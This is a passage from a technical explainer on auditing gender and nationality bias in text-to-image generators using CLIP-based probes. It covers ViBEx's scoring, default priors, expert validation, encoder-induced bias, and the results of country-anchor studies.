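- P(concept) is the average similarity between the concept and all 100 images.

Call the two average similarities s₁ and s₂. The average over all the images is (s₁ + s₂)/2, so

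P(anchor 1 | concept) = (s₁ × 1/2) / ((s₁ + s₂)/2) = s₁ / (s₁ + s₂)

Suppose the concept has an average cosine of 0.30 with the pictures of women and 0.20 with the pictures of men. The rescaled similarities are 0.65 and 0.60, and the score for "woman" is 0.65/1.25 = 0.52. A reader who took this for a probability would conclude that the concept is almost perfectly balanced.

Yet a gap of 0.10 is large for CLIP. *CLIPScore* (2021), which introduced a way to grade image captions with CLIP, reports no negative cosines between images and texts in any of the four collections it examined. *Faster Diffusion* (2023) cites the same work for a usual range of roughly 0 to 0.4. With cosines in that range, the rescaled similarities lie between 0.5 and 0.7, and the Bayes score must lie between 0.42 and 0.58. ViBEx uses a larger version of CLIP, so its exact limits may differ, but the scores fall in a narrow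 range mainly because of the rescaling.

The difference between the two anchors' scores shows what the formula really computes:

P(anchor 1 | concept) − P(anchor 2 | concept) = (cos₁ − cos₂) / (cos₁ + cos₂ + 2)

The denominator lies between 2 and 2.8 for cosines in the usual range, so it changes little from one concept to the next. An anchor's own score is one half plus half of this difference, which is roughly one half plus a fifth of the plain difference in average cosine. The score can still show which of 20 concepts leans furthest toward "woman", but the theorem adds no information beyond the subtraction.

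The compression also makes strong associations look nearly gray unless the software stretches Eschner and colleagues' color scale. The scale runs from gray at 0.5 to an anchor's full color at 1, and no realistic concept could come close to 1.

### Why a similarity is not a likelihood

The true likelihood of gray hair given "woman" is the share of the "woman" images that show gray hair. If 3 of the 50 do, it is 0.06. ViBEx would instead use an average similarity of perhaps 0.6, and that average would be much the same if none of the women had gray hair.

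Similarities also don't follow the rules of probability, as likelihoods must. "Gray hair", "blond hair" and "black hair" are mutually exclusive, so for pictures of one person their probabilities can't add up to more than 1. But if cosines are never negative, each description gets a rescaled similarity of at least 0.5, and the three add up to at least 1.5.

Nor is there anything special about adding 1 to the cosine before dividing. Other conversions are just as easy to defend, and they give very different results for the same pair of cosines, 0.30 and 0.20:

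| Conversion | Score for the first anchor |
|---|---|
| Rescale to between 0 and 1, then divide by the sum (ViBEx) | 0.52 |
| Divide the raw cosine by the sum | 0.60 |
| CLIP's own conversion | 0.99995 |

CLIP's own conversion is a *softmax*, which divides each cosine by a number called the temperature, applies the exponential function, and then divides each result by the sum of the results. *Bridging the Confidence Gap* (2026) gives the temperature as 0.01, which CLIP learned during training. Dividing by 0.01 turns a gap of 0.10 into a gap of 10, and e¹⁰ is about 22,000, so the higher-scoring of two options gets 0.99995. But the softmax normally chooses between several descriptions of one picture, whereas a forward query compares two sets of pictures with one description, so 0.99995 isn't the correct answer either.

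The theory behind CLIP's training explains why dividing one similarity by another has no clear meaning. *Weighted Point Set Embedding for Multimodal Contrastive Learning Toward Optimal Similarity Metric* (2024) restates a known result about the similarity that this kind of training would ideally produce. For a picture x and a text t, it is

g(x, t) = ln [p(x, t) / (p(x) × p(t))] + constant

The fraction compares how often the picture and the text occur together with how often they would do so by chance. In CLIP, g corresponds to the cosine divided by the temperature. For two pictures x and y and the same text, subtracting removes both the constant and p(t):

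g(x, t) − g(y, t) = ln [p(t | x) / p(t | y)]

With a perfect encoder, an evaluator could get a ratio of likelihoods by subtracting one similarity from another and applying the exponential function. ViBEx divides the similarities instead. Even the ideal ratio would concern captions, because p(t | x) is the chance that picture x comes with the text t in the training data. This differs from the chance that the person in the picture has gray hair, since people often leave hair color out of captions.

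A probability is *calibrated* if predictions made with 70% confidence are right about 70% of the time. Developers usually calibrate an encoder's probabilities by adjusting the temperature until the scores fit a set of labeled examples. *Language as a Label* (2025), which tested encoders on photographs of everyday postures, found that a single temperature brought the confidence of CLIP-type encoders closer to their accuracy. This worked less well for SigLIP, which is trained to score each image-text pair separately.

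An evaluator could calibrate a probe in the same way by labeling some generated images for gray hair. But an evaluator who has labeled the anchor images could count the gray-haired people in them without the probe. A temperature that suits gray hair also may not suit "happy" or "bright colors".

### Looking at the images behind a score

Eschner and colleagues describe the Bayes score as a quick approximation and don't expect anyone to rely on it alone. ViBEx offers three kinds of plot for checking it, all of which use the images as data points.

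A *strip plot* has one row for each anchor and places every image according to its similarity to the test concept. For "gray hair", the highest-scoring pictures are a few gray-haired men. A few men would barely change an average over 50 images, and the change would look the same as a slight difference across all 50. Strip plots also make mistakes easy to see, such as the dark silhouette at the top of the row for "picture that shows a black person".

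The *intersectional scatterplot* puts one test concept on each axis and outlines each picture in its anchor's color. One expert used it with "woman" and "traditional clothing" as the test concepts and Germany and Nigeria as the anchors. The pictures in the top right corner, which matched both descriptions well, were of Nigerian women in traditional clothing. A query for "traditional clothing" alone would have shown the lean toward Nigeria, but not that it seemed stronger for women.

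For an inverse query, ViBEx places all the anchor images and the five new ones on a scatterplot. An image's horizontal position is

x(I) = s(I, anchor 2) − s(I, anchor 1)

and its vertical position is its similarity to the test concept. This layout includes two checks. The two sets of anchor images should separate from left to right, because otherwise CLIP can't distinguish the anchors and the horizontal position of the new images means little. The new images should also lie above the anchor images, because otherwise the model may not have drawn the concept at all. Both conditions held for the five gray-haired people.

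A strip plot can't show how often the model draws women, because every session starts with the same number of images for each anchor.

### Who the model draws by default

Suppose that a model gives a scarf to 30% of the women it draws and 15% of the men. These are true likelihoods, so the problem with similarities doesn't arise. With equal priors, Bayes' theorem gives

P(woman | scarf) = (0.30 × 0.5) / (0.30 × 0.5 + 0.15 × 0.5) = 0.67

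Now suppose that the model draws men 80% of the time when the prompt doesn't specify a gender. In 1,000 such pictures, there would be

| | Pictures | With a scarf |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 200 | 60 |
| Men | 800 | 120 |

Only 60 of the 180 people with scarves are women, so P(woman | scarf) is 0.33. We would now expect two out of three people in scarves to be men, even though the likelihoods that linked scarves with women have not changed.

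Both figures are correct answers, but to different questions. Scarves are twice as common among the women, and a forward query is meant to detect this. Most people in scarves are men, which is what users would notice if they asked for "a person with a scarf". The prior connects the two, and the relationship is easiest to see with odds:

odds of woman given scarf = (0.30 / 0.15) × (0.20 / 0.80) = 2 × 1/4 = 1/2

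A default of 80% men is realistic. Lyu and colleagues labeled 2,000 images from Stable Diffusion 3 Medium by hand. They found that 72.8% showed a man, 20.0% showed a woman, and 7.2% showed no one whose gender they could determine. Men make up 78% of the images where gender was clear. With that default, a trait has to be 3.6 times as common among women as among men before most people shown with it are women. The 78% is an average over 100 prompts, 40 of which name a profession, so the figure for a plain "person" may be different.

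It might seem that ViBEx could solve the problem by replacing the prior of 1/2 with a measured one. With 20% women and 80% men, the concept that scored 0.52 would then get

(0.65 × 0.20) / (0.65 × 0.20 + 0.60 × 0.80) = 0.21

Even a concept with the largest gap that CLIP's usual range allows (0.70 against 0.50) would reach only 0.26. Every concept would come out as male, including "nurse", even though Stable Diffusion 3 Medium drew only women for that word in Lyu and colleagues' sample. The similarities span too narrow a range to move the result far from the prior. A measured prior helps only when combined with real frequencies.

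The prior also differs between models. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) analyzed 3,200 images that two commercial systems generated from neutral prompts. Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image mostly drew women, and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 mostly drew men. Assuming equal priors for the Google system would therefore overestimate how often men appear.

The word a prompt uses for a person can reverse the default gender. GPT Image 1.5 drew men more than 90% of the time for "a human being" and "an individual", but women 72.5% of the time for "someone". An evaluator who measures the default with one of these words can't assume it holds for a probe that uses another.

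Open models seem steadier in this respect. *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) tested five of them, including Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, on 3,217 prompts that mention no gender. Each model generated 200 images per prompt, and software labeled the people by gender. Switching between openings such as "a person", "someone" and "a friend" did not significantly skew the images toward either gender. The subject of the prompt mattered far more. Most of the images showed men when the prompt put a person in a named place. For prompts that paired a person with an object, the most common share of women was about 40%.

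The calculation with the scarf assumes that pictures for "a person with a scarf" resemble the ordinary pictures that happen to include scarves, but a model doesn't generate pictures by selecting from that subset. The word "scarf" may directly evoke fashion photographs of women, so combining the default with the forward result only roughly predicts the outcome that an inverse query measures directly.

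### What four experts found

Eschner and colleagues invited four experts in AI, media ethics and digital humanism to look for biases in Stable Diffusion 3 that they hadn't known about. After practicing on pictures of old and futuristic cars, each expert explored one or two pairs of anchors while thinking aloud. Sessions lasted 60 to 90 minutes, and at the end the experts listed the concepts they considered biased.

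Three of the experts explored gender and listed 20 concepts. They tested 16 with forward queries and four with inverse queries, partly because a server problem kept one expert from running any inverse queries.

| Query | Toward "woman" | Toward "man" | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse | beautiful, dark skin | person, happy | – |
| Forward | naked shoulders, bare skin, long hair, Asian, nurse, bright colors, young | standing, doctor, black and white, old, business look, professional, boss | serious, child |

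To check the list, the researchers generated 50 new images for each concept, 1,000 in all, and counted the women and men. They used a classifier trained on FairFace, a collection of 108,501 photographs balanced across seven racial groups (Kärkkäinen and Joo, 2019). The classifier doesn't use CLIP, so the check avoids repeating CLIP's mistakes. However, it works only on visible faces, and images generated to show bare shoulders may not always include a face.

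All four inverse findings held. Of the seven forward findings toward "woman", those for "nurse", "long hair" and "bright colors" held. The other four did not, and the new images for those four showed more men than women.

Eschner and colleagues think the reason is probably Stable Diffusion 3's general tendency to draw men. As in the scarf example, bare skin may be more common in the model's pictures of women than in its pictures of men, yet most of the people it draws for "bare skin" may still be men. They suggest other causes for two concepts. "Naked shoulders" may be too specific to appear often in the training data, and "young" is ambiguous, since the model drew children for it.

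Girrbach and colleagues' results also support the explanation. The five models they studied defaulted to men except in activities, places, objects and jobs stereotypically associated with women. Women made up about 96% of the people in nursing jobs and 88% of those looking after babies, but only 3% of those mowing lawns. "Nurse" and "long hair" are the kind of concept that can override this default.

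### What the validation can confirm

The researchers call the failed forward findings "false positives", which is somewhat unfair because they tested both kinds of finding with an inverse query. They counted who appeared in new pictures of bare skin, using a face classifier in place of CLIP. This repeated the inverse measurement with more images, but it checked the forward findings against something the forward query doesn't measure. To test a forward finding directly, the researchers could have generated new pictures of women and men and counted how many showed bare skin.

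The male default also makes findings of bias toward "man" too easy to confirm. If the model mostly draws men, then almost any concept will produce mostly men, whether or not it has anything to do with gender. For example, in Lyu and colleagues' hand-labeled images from Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, everyone whose gender was clear was a man when the prompt described someone standing, and the same was true for sitting.

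The same doubt applies to "happy", one of the four inverse findings. Lyu and colleagues didn't test that word, but they tested three similar ones. Of the people with a clear gender, 70% were men for "cheerful", 65% for "friendly" and 100% for "laughing", compared with an average of 78% over all prompts. With only 20 images per prompt, these differences could be chance. Still, an evaluator shouldn't describe happiness as a male trait in this model without comparing "a happy person" with "a person".

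Adding a comparison with a neutral prompt is simple. If 80% of the images for "a person" and 80% of those for "a happy person" show men, then "happy" contributes nothing to the imbalance. If only 60% of the images for "a happy person" show men, the word is associated with women, even though most of the happy people are men.

By this standard, the surviving findings toward "woman" are the most convincing on the list, because each had to outweigh the default. These findings are for "beautiful", "dark skin", "nurse", "long hair" and "bright colors". Eschner and colleagues believe they are the first to report the associations for "dark skin" and "bright colors".

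They also conclude that five images per inverse query provide reliable insight. Four successes are too few to establish this, but a calculation supports it for strong associations. If 80% of the images for a concept show men, at least three of five will do so 94% of the time. If the true share is 60%, that falls to 68%, so five images often miss a weak association or get its direction wrong.

The classifier introduces a small bias of its own. Lyu and colleagues tested the FairFace classifier on generated images from three models and found that it labeled 98.7% of the men correctly but only 88.3% of the women. Suppose that the true share of women for a concept is 55%. The classifier would report

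0.883 × 0.55 + 0.013 × 0.45 = 0.49

and a slight majority of women would become a slight majority of men. Above 56%, the error no longer reverses the result. It could therefore explain a failed finding only if the concept was close to balanced.

### What an automatic search missed

Users of ViBEx have to think of test concepts themselves, so Eschner and colleagues checked whether software would suggest the same ones. They gave their anchor prompts for gender and location to TIBET, Chinchure and colleagues' system, in which a language model proposes kinds of bias to investigate. The proposals covered 12 of the 24 concepts the experts listed for the two topics.

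TIBET's language model suggested general categories, such as age group, occupation and appearance. These covered "old", "boss" and "doctor", but not "happy", "bright colors" or any of the other concepts that the experts had tested with inverse queries. One likely reason is that the language model makes its suggestions from the prompt alone, before any image exists, while the experts could see the images. The prompt "picture that shows a woman" gives no sign that the picture will be brighter than one of a man.

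The figure of one half depends on what counts as covered. "Appearance" was among the suggestions for both women and men, and a generous reader could take it to include long hair and bare skin. The comparison also used only the first step of TIBET, with GPT-3.5, which was already an old language model at the time. TIBET's later steps, which analyze the pictures, might have revealed some of the missing concepts.

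The language model's suggestions were also biased. It proposed looking at occupation in pictures of men but not in pictures of women. It proposed economic and political aspects and the contrast between city and countryside for Nigeria, but tourism for Germany. An evaluator who followed these lists would look for signs of poverty only in the Nigerian pictures, and could easily report a difference that comes from the questions rather than from the pictures. Applying all the suggestions to both anchors avoids this.

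People also miss things and tend to find what they expect. Eschner and colleagues therefore recommend that software test many general concepts while people look for more specific ones. *Vipera* (2025) describes a later, similar tool that displays the contents of generated images as a graph of objects and their attributes, and uses a language model to suggest aspects the user hasn't explored yet. In an experiment with 24 people experienced in auditing AI, the tool helped them navigate large numbers of images and organize their findings.

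## What the embedding model adds to the result

Every association score depends on two trained models, the generator that made the pictures and the encoder that compares them, and each has its own associations. If pictures of doctors score closer to "man", the generator may have drawn mostly men. But the encoder may also link white coats with men, and then even pictures of women doctors would score closer to "man" than they should.

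As a rough approximation, the two leans add up:

association score ≈ lean in the pictures + lean added by the encoder

A bias score of 0.04 could be 0.04 from the text-to-image model and 0 from the embedding model, 0.01 and 0.03, or 0.06 and −0.02. Generating more pictures makes the total more precise but doesn't separate the two contributions. To separate them, an evaluator needs pictures whose contents are already known.

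### Testing CLIP on photographs

Eschner and colleagues ran two tests of this kind on ViBEx's encoder, choosing 50 FairFace photographs by hand for each anchor. One test compared photographs of women and men with the word "beard", and the other compared photographs of Latino and white people with the word "person". They used the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, whose statistic, D, is the largest difference, across all cutoffs, between the shares of the two groups that score below the cutoff. D is 0 if the two groups have identical scores and 1 if their scores don't overlap.

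D was 0.653 for "beard" (p < 0.001) and 0.16 for "person" (p = 0.548). Eschner and colleagues conclude that CLIP is reliable enough for a first estimate.

The "beard" result shows that CLIP can detect beards, since some of the men had them and the women didn't. But CLIP might also give clean-shaven men a higher "beard" score than women just because they are men. The test would have come out the same way, so it doesn't rule out a bias from CLIP itself. Comparing women with clean-shaven men would show whether there is one.

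The "person" result is weak evidence because the samples were small. The test makes a large lean unlikely but could easily have missed a small one. With 50 photographs per group, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic D has to reach about 0.28 before p falls below 0.05. A t-test is usually better than the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test at detecting a shift in the average. But if CLIP's average score for "person" differed between the groups by a fifth of a standard deviation, about the size of T2IAT's effect for science and arts, even a t-test would detect the difference only about 17% of the time. It would detect a difference of half a standard deviation about 70% of the time.

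CLIP also seems to classify race less accurately than gender. *Embedding Arithmetic* (2026) reports that, on a curated set of images, CLIP classified gender perfectly but race correctly only about 85% of the time. An encoder that confuses two groups will tend to understate any difference between them.

The word "male" produced a slight lean toward white faces in the balanced photographs. Eschner and colleagues suggest that CLIP may treat white people as "more male", but they report no significance test, and a few more beards among the white men could also explain the lean. The dark silhouette that scored highest for "black person" is a clearer failure of the encoder, because CLIP apparently matched the color rather than the ethnicity.

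Larger studies give strong evidence that CLIP is itself biased. *Evaluating CLIP* reports that in OpenAI's experiment with face photographs, CLIP put 16.5% of the men and 9.8% of the women in a crime-related category. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* summarizes work by Wolfe and Caliskan, who found that CLIP tends to match white and male faces with plain "person" and other faces with labels that name a race or gender. This tendency can affect any probe that compares pictures with the word "person".

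*Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo et al., 2026) tested CLIP and several reward models, which rate the quality of generated images, on sets of images that differ mainly in the race or gender of the person shown. The models generally gave higher scores to men in jobs held mostly by men in the United States, and to women in jobs held mostly by women. The exceptions favored men, whose faces still scored higher in a substantial number of jobs held mostly by women.

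### The argument that Stable Diffusion uses CLIP too

Ghosh and Caliskan acknowledge that CLIP's embeddings are biased. They argue that using these embeddings is still appropriate because Stable Diffusion 2.1 uses the same ones, and that the results therefore show Stable Diffusion's biases, not CLIP's.

CLIP has a text encoder and an image encoder, but Stable Diffusion uses only a text encoder to generate pictures. Ghosh and Caliskan's scores compare pictures with pictures, so they depend entirely on the image encoder. Any bias in the image encoder therefore affects the scores, regardless of what the text encoder does.

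Stable Diffusion learned from LAION-5B, a collection of image-text pairs filtered with CLIP, so CLIP's associations may have indirectly influenced which pictures the generator learned from. That might explain why the two models have similar biases, but it doesn't make CLIP a neutral measure of the results.

When the anchors are written descriptions, using the generator's text encoder in the evaluation can distort the result further. If the encoder places "nurse" close to "woman", the generator may draw more women for "nurse". An evaluator who then uses the same encoder to compare ordinary pictures of women with the word "nurse" will measure the encoder's bias a second time.

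The premise was also doubtful in 2023 and has become more so. Ghosh and Caliskan describe Stable Diffusion's text encoder as CLIP ViT-L/14, but Stability AI had switched to OpenCLIP, a separately trained version of CLIP, with Stable Diffusion 2. Stable Diffusion 3 combines two CLIP text encoders with T5, a language model trained only on text. Qwen-Image uses a large model from the Qwen family instead of CLIP.

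ViBEx is close to an ideal case for the argument, because the version of CLIP it uses also provides one of Stable Diffusion 3's text encoders. Yet the silhouette scored highest for "black person", and "male" was more closely associated with white faces even in real photographs.

Ghosh and Caliskan have better support for their findings in their human ratings. They compared pairs of images by eye and sorted them into five categories, from "very similar" to "very dissimilar". "Very similar" pairs mostly had cosines between 0.63 and 0.80, and "somewhat similar" pairs between 0.51 and 0.63. They report strong agreement between the categories and the scores, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.84, where 1 is perfect. This makes it hard to dismiss the large gap between "man" and "person of nonbinary gender" as a quirk of CLIP. But the categories are too broad to confirm the much smaller gap between "man"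 and "woman", whose scores fall into different categories only because the one for "man", 0.64, is just above the 0.63 boundary.

### How a biased embedding affects generation

*Bias Begets Bias* (Kuchlous, Li and Wang, 2024) examines the effects of biased embeddings before and after an image is generated, starting with text. In CLIP, "nurse" has a cosine similarity of 0.973 with "female nurse" and 0.951 with "male nurse". "Firefighter" has a similarity of 0.919 with the female version and 0.971 with the male version. Nine of the 12 occupations tested were closer to the male version, and the exceptions were nurse, receptionist and hairdresser.

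They then proved that a close enough match between two prompts must affect the pictures. A diffusion model such as Stable Diffusion starts from noise and removes it step by step, and the prompt's embedding guides each step. If two embeddings are nearly identical, the model makes nearly the same adjustment at every step and ends up with nearly the same range of pictures. With e for the embedding of a prompt, the bound is

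TV ≤ √T × L × ‖e(nurse) − e(female nurse)‖

TV, the total variation distance, measures how much the mix of pictures differs between the two prompts. It is 0 if the mixes are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common. T is the length of the denoising process, and L limits how strongly a change in the embedding can affect the model's output. If the right-hand side is close to zero, almost all of the model's pictures for "nurse" must show women.

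As Kuchlous and colleagues say, the theorem applies only if the two embeddings are extremely close, so it isn't enough for "nurse" to be closer to "female nurse" than to "male nurse". For embeddings of length 1, a cosine of 0.973 corresponds to a distance of 0.23, and 0.951 to a distance of 0.31. Neither distance is tiny, so we can't use the proof to predict how many women Stable Diffusion will draw.

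The researchers therefore trained a small image model from scratch on 12,000 pictures each of nurses, philosophers and people in general, with equal numbers of men and women in every category. For the prompts, they used word embeddings in which "nurse" is closer to "woman" and "philosopher" is closer to "man". Any gender imbalance in the output would then have to come from the embeddings, not from the numbers of men and women in the training pictures.

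| Prompt | Cosine with "man" | Cosine with "woman" | Women in the generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 0.255 | 0.441 | 59.6% |
| Person | 0.534 | 0.547 | 50.4% |
| Philosopher | 0.290 | 0.176 | 44.6% |

The imbalances are in the expected directions, but the evidence doesn't fully support the conclusion that biased embeddings alone "can cause biased outputs". The pictures were only 64 pixels wide, and two reviewers could label just 109 of the nurses and 130 of the philosophers. The proportion for nurses is about two standard errors from one half, while the proportion for philosophers is only 1.2 standard errors away, which could easily be chance. The difference between nurses and philosophers is more convincing, at 2.3 standard errors.

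Encoders can also influence a generator through tuning, because developers often adjust image models to raise the score from CLIP or a reward model. Abdel Magid and colleagues imitated this by adjusting the starting noise of pictures of people whose race was known, using prompts that didn't mention race. When they maximized CLIP's score, 36.2% of the pictures of non-White people became pictures of White people. With HPS, a reward model built on CLIP, the share was 89.2%.

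They determined race with their own anchor probe, which compared each picture with average embeddings of portraits from the Chicago Face Database. The probe used CLIP as its encoder, so the 36.2% may partly reflect changes that are larger in CLIP's embeddings than they look to a person.

### How it affects evaluation

To test the encoder's own scoring, Kuchlous and colleagues collected photographs of male and female doctors and nurses from Google and compared every photograph with both "doctor" and "nurse". Because the photographs were the same for both words, differences in picture quality between the men and the women can't explain why the encoder scored one gender higher for "doctor" and the other higher for "nurse".

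| Word | Photographs of men | Photographs of women | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 0.800 | 0.780 | +0.020 |
| Nurse | 0.772 | 0.833 | −0.061 |

The researchers call these values cosine similarities, but they are about twice the top of CLIP's usual range for images and text. The researchers probably rescaled them, so the differences can't be compared directly with those in other studies. The directions of the differences are still informative and match the stereotype. They also support the suspicion that ViBEx's forward results for "doctor" and "nurse" came at least partly from CLIP.

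The study also overstates the practical effect. It says that a model drawing only male doctors and female nurses would score over 5% higher than a balanced one, but by the averages in the table, the advantage would be about 1.3% for doctors and 3.8% for nurses.

Even a small advantage for one gender in CLIP's scores matters when researchers use CLIP to evaluate methods for reducing bias. *LightFair* (2025) changes a generator's text encoder to make its pictures more balanced and uses CLIP, among other measures, to check that they still match their prompts. If such a method makes half the nurses men, the CLIP score may fall even though every picture still clearly shows a nurse.

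Kuchlous and colleagues propose scoring each picture against both "male doctor" and "female doctor" and keeping the higher value. In their test, this score stayed roughly constant as the share of men changed. It can't replace an association score, because it doesn't record which anchor scored higher, but it works well for checking whether the pictures for a test concept show that concept.

### Traditional dress and the choice of scorer

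Nationality raises the same problem. *Text-to-Image Models and Their Representation of People from Different Nationalities* (Alsudais, 2025) used DALL-E 3 to draw a couple cooking at home for each of 208 countries. In 110 of the pictures, at least one person wore traditional dress.

Alsudais then measured how well each picture matched its prompt, using three scorers. CLIP and ALIGN, a similar encoder, compute cosine similarities. GPT-4.1 mini, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, takes the picture as input and outputs a number. The table gives average scores, multiplied by 100, for the sentence "A couple from [country] cooking a meal in their home" with and without the country.

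| Scorer | Country named: traditional dress | Country named: other clothes | No country: traditional dress | No country: other clothes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 31.00 | 28.79 | 30.14 | 28.88 |
| ALIGN | 23.48 | 22.24 | 21.26 | 23.11 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 83.4 | 76.0 | 91.2 | 90.4 |

When the sentence named the country, all three scorers gave significantly higher scores to the pictures with traditional dress, although the sentence didn't mention clothes. The scorers may favor stereotypes, or some country names may be easier to match than others. The two groups of pictures show different countries, and each picture was scored against the name of its own country. A fair test would need pictures from the same country in both kinds of clothes.

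Leaving the country out of the sentence removes that difficulty, since every picture is then compared with the same text. CLIP still scored traditional dress higher, by 0.89 standard deviations, while ALIGN scored the other clothes higher, by 0.96. GPT-4.1 mini showed no significant difference. All three scored the same 208 pictures, so the direction of the result depended only on the choice of scorer.

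The results also depended on the activity shown. For pictures of people playing soccer, most of the differences were not significant, whether Alsudais grouped the pictures by traditional dress or by clothes impractical for the game. An evaluator therefore can't measure an encoder's preference for traditional dress once and subtract it from the result of every later probe.

### Light, smiles and brightness

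Encoders also respond to features that have nothing to do with the anchors. *Social perception of faces in a vision-language model* (Hausladen, Knott and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 18,000 computer-generated faces. Each of 100 starting faces had versions for two genders and three races, and age, smile, lighting and pose were varied separately in each version. The study compared the faces with phrases such as "a photo of a friendly person" and measured how much the similarity moved when only one feature changed.

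Smiling changed CLIP's scores more than age did, and lighting changed them about as much as age. The largest changes came from swapping one individual for another of the same race and gender. This is a good reason to include many different faces in a reference set, because a similarity score based on 50 pictures of what looks like the same woman mostly measures resemblance to her.

Lighting and pose raised or lowered the scores for flattering and unflattering words together, with correlations of 0.93 for lighting and 0.79 for pose. Much of this effect therefore cancels out when an evaluator compares two words on the same pictures, but it doesn't cancel in a forward query, which compares two sets of pictures with the same word. If the generator lights its pictures of women more evenly than its pictures of men, "friendly" and "dishonest" could both score higher on the pictures of women.

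Hausladen and colleagues reduce such effects by subtracting each picture's similarity to a neutral phrase, "a photo of a person". But pictures of Asian women matched that phrase significantly better than pictures of the other groups, and pictures of Black men matched it significantly worse. This doesn't fully match Wolfe and Caliskan's finding of a white, male default, but Wolfe and Caliskan tested which label fits a face best, and a face can match "person" well and "Asian woman" even better.

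Sirotkin and colleagues ran the image association test on 11 trained encoders and on a network with random weights, which had learned nothing but still showed a large number of "biases". They retested 13 of these after shuffling the pixels in the pictures of the concepts being compared, which destroys every shape but keeps the colors, and 11 remained. The pictures for "pleasant" tend to be brighter than those for "unpleasant", and pictures of light-skinned people are brighter than those of dark-skinned people, so brightness alone can produce an apparent racial bias.

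### Why a cosine of 0.9 may mean very little

A cosine of 0.9 between two CLIP text embeddings often doesn't indicate a close match. *Faces in Things, Faces in Nothing* (2026) compared "a face" with descriptions of five categories. In a small version of CLIP, the cosine was 0.946 for the human category and still 0.845 for the catch-all "other".

A simple model explains how this can happen. Suppose that every embedding has a part that all embeddings share and a part of its own. Let k be the length of the shared part, and let u and u′ be the directions of the two individual parts. For embeddings of length 1,

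cosine = k² + (1 − k²) × cos(u, u′)

If k is 0.9, two embeddings whose individual parts are unrelated still have a cosine similarity of 0.81. The next table applies the formula to two imaginary encoders that give identical results for the individual parts.

| | Cosine if the individual parts have similarity 0.4 | Cosine if they have similarity 0.2 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder with k = 0.9 | 0.886 | 0.848 | 0.038 |
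| Encoder with k = 0.5 | 0.550 | 0.400 | 0.150 |

Subtracting one anchor's similarity from another's removes the high baseline similarity, but the gaps still differ between encoders by a factor of four. An association score of 0.04 from one encoder may therefore represent as strong a lean as 0.15 from another. Real embeddings are messier, and the scale of similarities varies even within a single encoder. In CLIP, short texts about related things often have cosines above 0.9 with each other, while an image and a text that match well may have a cosine of 0.3.

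One solution is to standardize the scores. Abdel Magid and colleagues rescaled every model's scores on each dataset to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 before comparing models. The rescaled values depend on which images are in the dataset, so every encoder has to score the same images. An evaluator can also compare only the direction of each lean, or the order in which the test concepts rank.

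### Separating the encoder from the generator

The most direct way to check the embedding model's contribution is to repeat the probe on photographs in which the trait is equally common for both anchors. If generated pictures of women and men differ by 0.05 in their similarity to "smiling", and photographs with equally many smiles in each group differ by 0.02, then roughly 0.03 can be attributed to the generator. This assumes that the encoder treats generated pictures and photographs alike. Hausladen and colleagues provide some support for this assumption, since their artificial faces gave results similar to those from two collections of photographs on six common measures.

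An evaluator needs almost 400 photographs per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation, so fifty are too few. Kärkkäinen and Joo's FairFace dataset has more than enough photographs to compare groups by gender, age and ethnicity, though checking each photograph for the trait takes more work.

Another useful check is to use a second encoder, preferably one trained on images without text, such as DINO. It can't have learned stereotypes from captions, and switching to it reversed the result for two of the five sources of prompts in Wu and colleagues' study. But Sirotkin and colleagues' encoders were also trained without text, and most of them still showed biases. Agreement between CLIP and DINO makes a result more credible, but both could be responding to the same bright background. An encoder trained without text also can't run a forward query.

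Cropping every picture to the face removes the background, but it also discards clothing that the evaluator may want to study, and it may replace one source of error with another. In Abdel Magid and colleagues' tests, the scorers' preferences about occupations were strongest for faces alone and weaker when the pictures included uniforms and workplaces. The researchers suggest that the extra context partly suppresses the influence of gender.

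Masking is more flexible. The evaluator can cover the background in every picture with the same gray and run the probe, then cover the people instead and run it again. If "doctor" still leans toward "man" when no people are visible, the lean comes from the rooms and the lighting. Shuffling the pixels, as Sirotkin and colleagues did, tests whether color alone is enough to produce the lean. Eschner and colleagues suggest adding maps to ViBEx that highlight the parts of a picture responsible for its score. Such maps might have exposed the silhouette sooner.

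Human raters can catch errors that two encoders share, but they have stereotypes too. Wang and colleagues asked students which anchor a picture seemed more closely associated with. A student who associates science with men could answer "male" for a picture of an empty laboratory. It is better to hide the prompts from raters and ask them what is visible, such as whether the picture shows a woman, a beard or a smile.

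## What country and continent anchors have shown

The first large probes with country anchors appeared in 2023 and tested models that are now old. Three research teams each measured the national default differently, and they disagree about which countries are closest to it. A 2025 study applied a more elaborate method to newer models and concluded that the default looks American.

### "A person" in Stable Diffusion 2.1

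Ghosh and Caliskan compared their 50 images for "person" with the 50 images for each of 27 countries. The USA had the highest average similarity and Papua New Guinea the lowest.

| Country in the prompt | Similarity to "person" |
|---|---|
| USA | 0.77 |
| UK | 0.76 |
| Australia | 0.74 |
| New Zealand | 0.72 |
| Germany | 0.71 |
| France | 0.69 |
| Canada | 0.68 |
| Italy | 0.64 |
| Russia | 0.61 |
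| China, Japan, Mexico | 0.47 |
| 14 other countries | 0.34–0.46 |
| Papua New Guinea | 0.31 |

No country scored between 0.47 and 0.61. The continents show a similar gap, with Europe (0.71), North America (0.68) and Oceania (0.64) well above Latin America (0.49), Asia (0.43) and Africa (0.41). The figures for Africa and Asia are reversed between the study's abstract and its results section, but the difference is too small to matter.

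Ghosh and Caliskan conclude that Stable Diffusion's default person is a light-skinned Western man. The evidence for "Western" is much stronger than the evidence for "man", since the gap between the two groups of countries is 0.14, compared with 0.05 between "man" and "woman". But when the prompt named a country, "person" was still closer to "man" than to "woman" for 23 of the 27 countries. It was equally close to both for Papua New Guinea, and closer to "woman" for Bangladesh, Mexico and Egypt, with a wide gap for Egypt (0.61 for "woman" and 0.44 for "man").

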